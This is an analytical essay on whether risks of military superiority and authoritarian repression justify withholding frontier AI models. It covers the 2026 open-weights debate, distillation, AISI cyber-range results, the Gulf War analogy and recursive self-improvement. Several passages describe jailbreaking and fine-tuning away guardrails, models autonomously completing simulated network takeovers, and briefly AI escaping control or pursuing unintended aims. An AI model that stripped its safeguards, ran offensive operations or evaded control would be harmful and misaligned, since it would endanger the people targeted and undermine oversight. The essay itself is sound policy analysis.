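# Military superiority and authoritarian misuse as reasons to limit the release of the most capable AI models

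## The argument and its four premises

Developers of AI models can publish a model for anyone to download, or keep it on their own computers and sell access to it. One argument against publishing the most capable models is that a state with the best AI might gain a military advantage that its rivals could never undo, or might watch and coerce its own population so completely that organised opposition becomes nearly impossible. People who make this argument usually have an authoritarian state in mind, most often China, and they conclude that developers should hold back any model that would bring such a state closer to either outcome. The argument is older than the current models, but it reached a wide public in July 2026, when much of the American technology industry and the head of one leading AI company disagreed in print about openly published models.

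### The exchange of July 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, prompted the debate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration had been considering action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies, investors and foundations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land, a news site on marketing technology, counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft; a later copy hosted by Microsoft has more than 270. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

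Most of the signatories' case is economic. Open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own or paying top prices for routine tasks. They also create competition among developers and among sellers of chips and cloud services, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, to fund shared training resources, and to be sparing with restrictions on open models. Their letter does not mention China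 or any other foreign government, and the attackers they discuss are hackers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models and that such models are a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He then described two "nightmare scenarios" from his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than those of the United States and use them to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress their own people to an extreme degree. His secondary concern is that someone could use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself could pursue aims its makers did not intend.

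On the primary concern, Amodei wrote, "It is irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights", because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. On the secondary concern, he accepted that open weights may carry more risk than closed models. But he saw no use in banning American businesses from running open-weight models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

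Amodei also claimed that much of the US government shares his primary concern. As evidence he cited Vice President Vance and the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment. Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The assessment found that other powers' progress in AI was challenging American economic and security advantages. Both statements support a worry about strong rivals, but neither goes as far as warning of permanent superiority.

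Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei granted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Many of the signatories sell the chips, hosting and tools that people need to run open models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they do not show which claims are true.

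### Weights, access and copying

An AI model of the kind in dispute consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Computing power, or compute, mainly means specialised chips. The most capable models of a given time, called frontier models, need a great deal of compute, both to train and to serve many users or run many copies at once.

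A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights file, even if the training data and code stay secret. Exame's *Com ou sem China, cenário da IA pode ser de pesadelo* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek as examples, and contrasts them with the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, which customers use by subscription while the weights stay on the companies' servers. This second arrangement, called hosted access, lets the provider monitor what users do, refuse some requests and close accounts. Withholding a model means not publishing its weights, whether the company sells hosted access to the whole world or only to a few selected customers.

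Publication is irreversible because each download puts a complete copy on a machine that the developer does not control. The new owner can copy it again, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that the developer can then no longer revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse. Guardrails are the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters it places around it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, describes how users can get past them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, or by jailbreaking, which is wording a request so that the model's refusals fail. The July signatories do not dispute any of this, and they write that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions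 are hard to trace or reverse.

Keeping a model's weights private reduces what a rival can take from it but does not prevent all copying, because of a technique called distillation. A developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model part of the first one's ability with much less compute. The technique is common and often legitimate, and companies use it on their own models, but it also works on a competitor's. TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the accusation is right, a determined foreign laboratory can extract a good deal of a model's ability without access to its weights.

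### The premises and how they fit together

The signatories oppose restrictions and Amodei disclaims a ban, so neither side of the July exchange laid out the full case for withholding. Its supporters' reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI can give a state lasting military superiority.
2. The same models can enable deep repression.
3. Publishing a model brings such a state closer to the capability.
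4. The reduction in danger outweighs the cost of withholding, and no narrower measure achieves it.

Therefore developers should not publish the most capable models.

Military superiority and deep repression are separate dangers, and the argument needs only one of them. Amodei argues in his essay that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. So a reader who doubts that AI could decide a war may still reach the conclusion through repression alone. The military case depends largely on whether the advantage would be "lasting". Armies have often gained a technical edge and lost it when others caught up, and a temporary edge would be a weak reason for a standing rule against publication.

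The premise about publication is a causal claim, so judging it requires comparing what happens if the developer publishes the model with what happens if it does not. A state gains little from downloading a model if it already has one as good, or could soon build, buy or steal one.

A little notation makes the structure plain. Let *p*₁ be the probability that some state reaches permanent superiority or deep repression if a developer publishes a given model, and *p*₀ the probability if the developer withholds it. Let *H* be the harm of that outcome and *C* everything the world loses through withholding. Withholding is worth its cost only if

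(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *C*,

and even then only if no cheaper measure would lower the probability as much. Supporters of withholding tend to dwell on *H*, which may well be enormous. But *H* multiplies a difference. If publication barely changes the odds, the left side stays small, however terrible the outcome. The difference could even be negative, for instance if withholding concentrated power in the hands of whoever keeps the model. Neither side in July offered an estimate of any of these quantities, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate *H* with confidence. The difference between the two probabilities is more open to evidence, since it depends on things that people can observe: how far other models trail the frontier, who has the chips, how well copying works.

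*C* includes most of what the July signatories praise, such as scrutiny by outside researchers and cheaper access. The argument also requires that no narrower measure suffice, which is hard to establish. Even Amodei, who accepts both dangers and considers them extremely grave, believes that chip controls address them more directly than any rule about open weights.

### Arming a rival, or being overtaken by one

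The worry about authoritarian states comes in two versions, which imply different policies. In one, publishing a model arms a rival, because a hostile government gets the result of American developers' expensive work. Members of the U.S. Congress reasoned in roughly this way in May 2024, when they introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department authority to put export controls on AI systems that threaten national security. One sponsor, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* (2024), that American technology and researchers must not "feed the Chinese Communist Party's military and surveillance state". Another sponsor, Michael McCaul, complained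 that the government could keep critical hardware from adversaries' armies but had no equally clear way to keep the software from them.

People disagreed about whether the bill would restrict publication at all. In a letter hosted by the ACLU (2024), a coalition of civil liberties and open technology groups warned that the bill would let the Commerce Department effectively ban the online publication of AI systems. The CyberWire likewise described it as removing obstacles to controlling exports of open-source AI. McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the controls would apply to closed systems and not to open-source models. Supporters writing through the Foundation for American Innovation called the worry unfounded, since the export authorities already exempt open-source technology. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last step that LegiScan's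 *US HB8315* (2024) records. The sponsors clearly believed that American AI could strengthen the Chinese army and police, but they did not agree, at least in public, that the remedy was to stop developers from publishing.

In Amodei's version of the argument, the danger is that an authoritarian state overtakes the United States, which it could do with models built in its own laboratories and never released. In his remark about irrelevance, "these models" are the ones that authoritarian governments build. The Chinese army can use a Chinese model whether or not the rest of the world can download it. The remark does not directly apply to a case in which an American company publishes its best model and the Chinese state downloads it. Amodei's views on distillation are more relevant to that case. He writes that copying through outputs can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American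 frontier, though never level with it or beyond. If outputs alone help that much, the weights themselves would presumably help at least as much, so the irrelevance claim cannot be extended to American releases without further argument.

The two versions also apply differently to the two dangers. A state that downloads a competitor's best model at most draws level with it on that model. To gain superiority, it would need something more, such as better chips in larger numbers or a better way of using the model militarily. In repression, the opponent is the state's own population, and a government can have far more AI capability than its citizens without leading the world in AI. The claim that publication arms a rival is therefore easier to defend for repression than for conquest, although politicians more often make it about military power.

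### Terrorists and criminals

A different argument against open weights concerns terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. It is probably the more familiar of the two, and people often confuse them. Amodei separates them in a footnote to his essay. He writes that seizing power depends on whether one actor can gather enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the actors to fear are those who are already powerful or closest to AI. People with little power can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence, and there the danger comes from the number of possible attackers.

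Few of the individuals and small groups who want to kill on a large scale have the training to do it. Amodei gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but failed because it lacked the expertise and resources. He worries that a capable model could coach an ordinary person through weeks or months of difficult laboratory work. Such attackers cannot train a frontier model themselves and depend on someone else's, so guardrails matter a great deal. The Decoder notes that AI laboratories know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological misuse with closed models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model or refuse their requests.

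A major state can train its own models, choose how they behave, and hire the experts a terrorist group lacks, so a refusal from a foreign provider only inconveniences it. A test showing that an open model helps an amateur handle a pathogen is good evidence about terrorism but almost no evidence about the military balance between states. The distinction is less clear for cyberattacks, because both governments and criminal gangs carry them out. Krishnamoorthi cited a future AI-enabled attack on American soil as a reason for the ENFORCE Act, and Amodei treats hacking both as a weapon of small groups and as a means of mass surveillance for the state with the strongest AI.

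### Where the argument came from

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains several of these ideas. He used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas; large models with downloadable weights did not yet exist in their present form. He noted that face recognition, automated sentiment analysis and data mining could help oppressive regimes target dissidents, and that military AI might set off arms races. Publishing the code of an autonomous weapon seemed undesirable to him, but he did not see these risks as a reason for general secrecy, because basic research has a very wide range of uses and nobody can release only the harmless ones. He expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

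Bostrom's more serious doubts about openness concerned the period just before the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race becomes tighter, and the leader can no longer pause, or accept a safety measure that slows its system, without losing its lead. Competitors then differ in their data and computing power, and computing power tends to go to those who are already rich and powerful, including existing governments. But he also thought that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI.

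Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) found it sincere but also called it a novella-length piece of marketing, because its remedies match the way Anthropic presents itself to customers. The essay is about what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which did not exist when he wrote it. He defines this as a model that is more able than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at many times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

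He names four tools that the owner of such a system might use to seize or keep power. The first is fully autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or even billions of armed drones, controlled by AI, might defeat any army and could also follow every citizen. The second is AI surveillance, with which a government could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. The third, AI propaganda, would work through personal agents that get to know people over years and use that knowledge to shape their opinions. The fourth is strategic decision-making, in which AI acts as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on diplomacy, war, research and the economy, and on how best to use the other tools.

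Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, followed by democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He says some of the tools have legitimate uses in defence, and he wants democracies to have those. His five proposed lines of defence begin with refusing to sell chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese state, and they do not include withholding model weights.

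The essay lists possibilities more convincingly than it shows that any of them would follow from a lead in AI. Amodei admits that much could turn out otherwise, and that he intends nothing in it to convey certainty or even likelihood. In September 2026 he again called a Chinese lead a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, objected in *The Race to What?* that Amodei had asserted the danger more than shown it. Bauschard asked on which capabilities a country must lead, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars.

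## Military superiority through more capable AI

A state has military superiority when it can defeat its rivals in war or make them back down by threatening war. Superiority is relative because it depends on what the rivals have and do. Whether AI could produce such an advantage is a separate question from how long it would last.

A lead on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, is weak evidence of military superiority, because a model can score highest on every benchmark before any army has worked out how to use it. Usefulness in the field is better evidence but still insufficient. An army may save thousands of hours by having a model translate intercepted messages or plan fuel deliveries and still have no advantage over a rival that does the same.

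Superiority is also much less than a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the advantage needed depends on the period, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

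In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants debated historical precedents for conquest through better technology. JoshuaFox proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which he said a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that the Spaniards had also brought diseases, taken rulers hostage and recruited large numbers of local rebels. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted that AI would be as useful in war as in productive work, because war also requires many people and a lot of equipment. He thought that if a company came to dominate the economy through AI, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than to be conquered by it. He made an exception for very fast changes that took most of the world by surprise. His objection applies less to a state like China,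 which already has the people and equipment.

A state would be militarily superior if, for instance, it could disable a rival's fleet for the weeks it takes to overrun a neighbour, even if it could not rule the world. AI might give a state such superiority through cyber operations, large numbers of autonomous weapons, better intelligence and planning, or faster weapons research.

### Cyber operations

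In a cyber operation, the model has to find weaknesses in the enemy's software, write code that exploits them, and move from the first machine it breaks into to the ones it is targeting. The state also needs chips to run many copies of the model, information about the target network, and a way into it. Of the four routes, this is probably the easiest to test, because researchers can build a practice network from the kinds of software that real organisations use.

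The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built two such practice networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports AISI's results for an Anthropic model with restricted access. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. It was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

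Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. It failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial controls.

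A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are rough because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but it is hard to dispute that the length is increasing.

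### From a simulated takeover to a disabled army

Suppose that a government had the model that completed "The Last Ones" and wanted to use it to disable a rival's air defences. Its attackers would face several problems that the range leaves out:

- They would have to get in. AISI starts the model inside the network. A military network may have no connection to the internet, so entry could take a spy, a stolen password or a tampered piece of equipment.
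- They would have to avoid detection. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. For this reason AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.
- They would have to handle unfamiliar machines. The ranges simulate small business networks, whereas a radar or a missile battery may run software that the attackers have never seen and cannot buy for practice.
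- They would have to do damage that lasts. An intruder with full control of a network can shut it down, but its owners may be able to isolate the affected machines, restore them from backups or fall back on radios and telephones.
- They would need aircraft, ships or troops ready to use the gap before the defenders closed it.

A criminal can keep trying until an attack works, but a military plan may need several networks to fail in the same hour. If each attempt succeeds 3 times in 10 and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If a military plan needs five separate networks to fall and each attack succeeds 6 times in 10, the chance that all five fall is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Attempts on real networks would not be independent, and a failed one might alert the defenders of the other four, so these figures only illustrate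 how much the usefulness of a given success rate depends on whether attacks can be repeated or must all succeed together.

Some tests have begun to include defences. *The Offensive Frontier* describes how Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the American government, set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs. Half of the score was for finding flaws in compiled software without seeing its source code, and half was for progress through a defended network, from first access to full administrator control. Only Claude Mythos got as far as full administrator control, according to The Next Web's September 2026 article *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

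So at least one model can get through some defences. However, the models in this test issued commands one at a time, without the supporting software they normally use. An army would certainly supply that software, and AISI writes that its own simple set-up understates what models can do with better tools. Ranking models without it may therefore exaggerate the leading model's advantage in practice.

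Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports that sceptics also dispute Mythos's lead because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. On AISI's cyber range, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as well as the second.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The British government also held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search its public code for vulnerabilities. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which describes these sessions, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that a high benchmark score does not always mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. The same caution applies to attackers. In a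 contest between two states, much depends on which side finds a flaw first, because an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that the defender has already repaired.

### Drones, planning and weapons research

A large force of autonomous weapons needs software that can recognise targets, steer without a pilot and coordinate thousands of machines while the enemy jams their radio links. A state that expects to lose thousands of drones a day also has to build thousands a day, along with their motors, batteries, explosives and chips, and it needs crews to transport, launch and repair them.

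Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines billions of drones in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He reaches that number by assuming that AI will first solve robotics, allowing robot factories to multiply and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. Nobody has built an industry or a force of that kind, so his numbers are forecasts about manufacturing as much as about AI, and a state that led in models but lacked the factories would not get the drones.

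For intelligence and planning, the model has to combine large amounts of information quickly enough for commanders to act on it before it goes out of date. In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI, an American company that sells AI services to the military, describes doing this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. One agent would process satellite images, while others would compare them with intercepted signals, follow political and economic changes, or run physical simulations. The company argues that advantage will come more from faster decisions than from stealthier jets or larger drone swarms. It has a commercial interest in this claim, and it describes what the systems are meant to do without reporting results.

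A planning system of this kind depends on the data it receives, and even a better model cannot read messages that nobody has intercepted. The state therefore needs satellites, listening posts and informants, and must keep them working after the enemy starts attacking them. Officers must also know when to overrule the system, particularly if the enemy is feeding it false signals, though a better model may well notice deceptions that people miss.

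Aschenbrenner focuses mainly on weapons research. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. This might produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade, and he thinks weapons nobody can yet imagine would matter more than hacking or drones. The models could also speed up AI research, which could affect whether a lead would last.

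The evidence so far concerns software. METR, a research group, measures how long a software task AI can complete, and AISI calculates from its results that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Faster programming should help with the parts of a weapon that are software, such as guidance, jamming and target recognition. It helps much less with an engine that has to run on a test stand or an explosive that has to stay stable in storage for years. Once the research is finished, somebody still has to manufacture the weapon and train people to use it. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles could slow progress, but he believes a decisive advantage would not require getting close to those limits.

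### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how large a technical advantage can be. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, winning the ground war in 100 hours, even though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technical lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

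He argues that a lead of a few decades in military technology was decisive in the 1991 Gulf War, and that superintelligence would squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. He concludes that a state that reached superintelligence one to three years before its rivals could defeat them as thoroughly as the coalition defeated Iraq. He adds that even a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

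The American defence analyst Stephen Biddle gave a different account of the war in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He agrees that the result was extraordinary, with the coalition losing fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. But he denies that technology alone explains it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing before the ground attack, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. Two US Marine divisions, mostly with 1960s tanks that lacked the new sights and armour, lost fewer tanks than the much better equipped US Army. In exercises in the Californian desert, American units with the most modern tanks almost always lost to an opposing force that simulated older Soviet tanks.

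The Iraqis' lack of skill alone does not explain the result either. Biddle points out that earlier armies had fought just as badly without losing so one-sidedly. He argues that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects, because the coalition's new weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in an earlier war.

He gives the example of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops destroyed a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles did not stop American shells, and they made the tanks' positions visible from thousands of metres away. The Iraqis' forward observers also failed to warn the main force. Many crews apparently mistook the first explosions for another air raid and left their tanks for the shelters.

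Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed this battle in a computer simulation, which Biddle used to test his theory by varying the Iraqi mistakes and the American equipment. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let the American gunners see through the sandstorm, and control of the air had led many Iraqis to stay out of their vehicles.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
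|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air control | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected in the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite their technology, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The thermal sights lost most of their value because a properly dug-in tank stays out of sight until the attackers come close. American skill mattered too. When the simulated cavalry kept its equipment but arrived strung out instead of together, its losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25.

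Biddle concluded that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less between equally skilled ones. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's analogy applies to a state that attacks an incompetent enemy, but much less to a war between two competent powers. A state with a better model also does not necessarily have a better army, because soldiers need training to use new weapons well. The coalition's soldiers had trained for years with the weapons they used to win the battle.

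The simulations still give reason to worry about a technological lead. A defence with only one of the two mistakes collapsed almost as completely as the real one, and few armies make no mistakes. Skill is also less separate from AI than it was from tank sights. A very capable model might plan the attack, train the troops and spot the enemy's errors, so a lead in AI could become a lead in skill as well. This is the best defence of Aschenbrenner's argument against Biddle, but it is a claim about future systems, which a war fought with tanks cannot test. Biddle also notes that simulation is not reality, and this one modelled a single battle on flat desert.

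The analogy also holds only if a lead in time becomes a lead in weapons. In 1991 the coalition had already built and distributed the equipment that gave it its advantage. A state with a two-year lead in superintelligence would have two years to invent new weapons, set up production and train its forces to use them. Aschenbrenner argues that automated factories would make this possible. Without them, the state might have many excellent designs after two years but too few weapons to win a war.

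### Wonder weapons and gradual shifts

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, distinguishes two ways in which advanced AI could change the balance of power. Jim Mitre works at RAND, an American policy institute with a long history of military work, and his testimony drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of mental tasks. The two ways count as two of the five problems. The other three are non-experts using AI to build dangerous weapons, AI systems escaping human control, and instability during the race to build AGI.

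A "wonder weapon" is a sudden capability that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. Mitre's example is a cyber weapon so good at finding holes in the enemy's defences that a single strike would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

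The AISI results make that example easier to imagine, but they do not come close to showing that it could happen. A disarming strike has to reach every system the enemy could use to retaliate, and do so before the enemy reacts. One missed system might be enough for a counterattack. The attacker would also have to be confident of success in advance, which is difficult without rehearsing on the enemy's real network.

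A systemic shift is slower. As armies adopt AI at scale, finding forces may become easier than hiding them, or large numbers of cheap weapons may beat small numbers of precise ones. Command might become more or less centralised. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, in which the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd expect increasingly advanced AI to transform armies and economies whether or not any company crosses a threshold called AGI.

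For a government worried about China, the date on which China obtains a particular model could matter enormously if wonder weapons are likely. If the change is gradual, China would still have to reorganise its forces, buy equipment and persuade its officers to trust the system after obtaining the model, and much of its success would depend on how well it did these things. The public evidence so far fits gradual change better, although a state that had developed a wonder weapon would be unlikely to reveal it.

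Belief in wonder weapons can have consequences even if nobody builds one. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would favour the first mover recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Mitre also warned that misjudging a rival's capability could lead a state to strike first.

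### Which routes need a frontier model

In cyber operations, how much a more capable model helps depends on the target. Another RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that models already on public sale can defeat poorly protected systems. It used hacking exercises that most people in an earlier experiment had failed to solve, even with eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, solved each exercise in under an hour using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The runs cost less than $20 altogether, and the prompts required no real knowledge of hacking.

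An army could therefore use an older model against a badly maintained port, factory or supplier. Sperisen and colleagues caution that their exercises, like AISI's ranges, had no active defenders. A frontier model probably matters a great deal against a hardened military network, because the defenders will have used the models they already have to find and fix the easier flaws. The attacker then needs a model that can find the remaining flaws before the defenders get a better model of their own.

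Of the military uses of AI, weapons research most plausibly requires the most capable models. An older model can write routine code and search the scientific literature, but Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI compresses a century of invention into far less time, requires systems more capable than the best human scientists. No model that anyone could withhold today would be enough by itself to produce that progress.

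The advantage of a more capable model is less consistent in intelligence work. Much of this work is translating, sorting images and summarising reports. A cheaper, less capable model can do these tasks well enough, and an army with millions of documents may prefer it. Strategic advice of the kind Amodei expects from his "virtual Bismarck" would presumably get better with every improvement in the model, though it is hard to see how a government could measure the benefit before a war.

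Autonomous weapons are probably the military use of AI that depends least on frontier models. A small drone has to carry its own computer and battery, so it cannot run a model that needs racks of chips in a data centre, and enemy jamming may cut off its contact with that data centre. Its makers need a small model that recognises vehicles and people reliably and runs on cheap chips. A frontier model might help them write and test the software, but a state with an older model and large drone factories could still field a formidable drone force.

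## What would make that superiority permanent

A military lead can last a few years or several decades, whatever its size. A state could make its superiority permanent by improving faster than its rivals for so long that they never recover, or by using a temporary lead to stop them from catching up.

Suppose that two states have AI whose capability, on some measure, doubles every 4 months, and that one state trails the other by 8 months. The leader is two doublings ahead, so it has 4 times the follower's capability. A year later both have doubled three more times, and the ratio is still 4. The follower never catches up, but it can do everything the leader can do 8 months later.

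If the leader's doubling time falls to 3 months while the follower's stays at 4, the leader doubles 8 times in the next two years and the follower 6 times. The ratio rises from 4 to 4 × 2⁸ ÷ 2⁶ = 16, and the follower would then need 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has reached by then. If instead the follower's doubling time falls to 3 months and the leader's stays at 4, they are level after two years.

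If capability is measured by the length of task that a model can complete, a ratio of 16 means that the leader's model can complete tasks 16 times as long. It does not mean that the leader has 16 times as many ships or a 16 times better chance of winning. Once both states can disable a certain radar, extra capability is of no further use against it, but a small difference can matter a great deal if it lets one side find a flaw that the other side's model misses.

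The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can also grow without the follower falling further behind in time. Suppose both states follow the same path, eight months apart, and progress speeds up until capability doubles every month. The leader is then eight doublings ahead, a ratio of 256. This is why people who expect AI to accelerate its own development worry about leads of only a few months. The ratio shrinks again when progress slows.

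### AI research that speeds itself up

Daniel Francis, who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, defended the idea of a permanent lead in Palladium magazine in August 2026. He writes that atomic weapons and stealth technology gave advantages that eroded quickly, whereas an advantage in AI grows once models do AI research better than people (Francis, 2026). He argues that the first country to reach that point might keep its lead permanently, and might use its models to hack and disrupt the training of other countries' models. He does not estimate how strong the effect would be.

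In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They model a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which yield a more capable model from the same compute, and that model helps with the next round of research. A weaker loop still helps, but the developer has to keep adding people and chips to maintain the pace.

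The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much effective research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, which they derive from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

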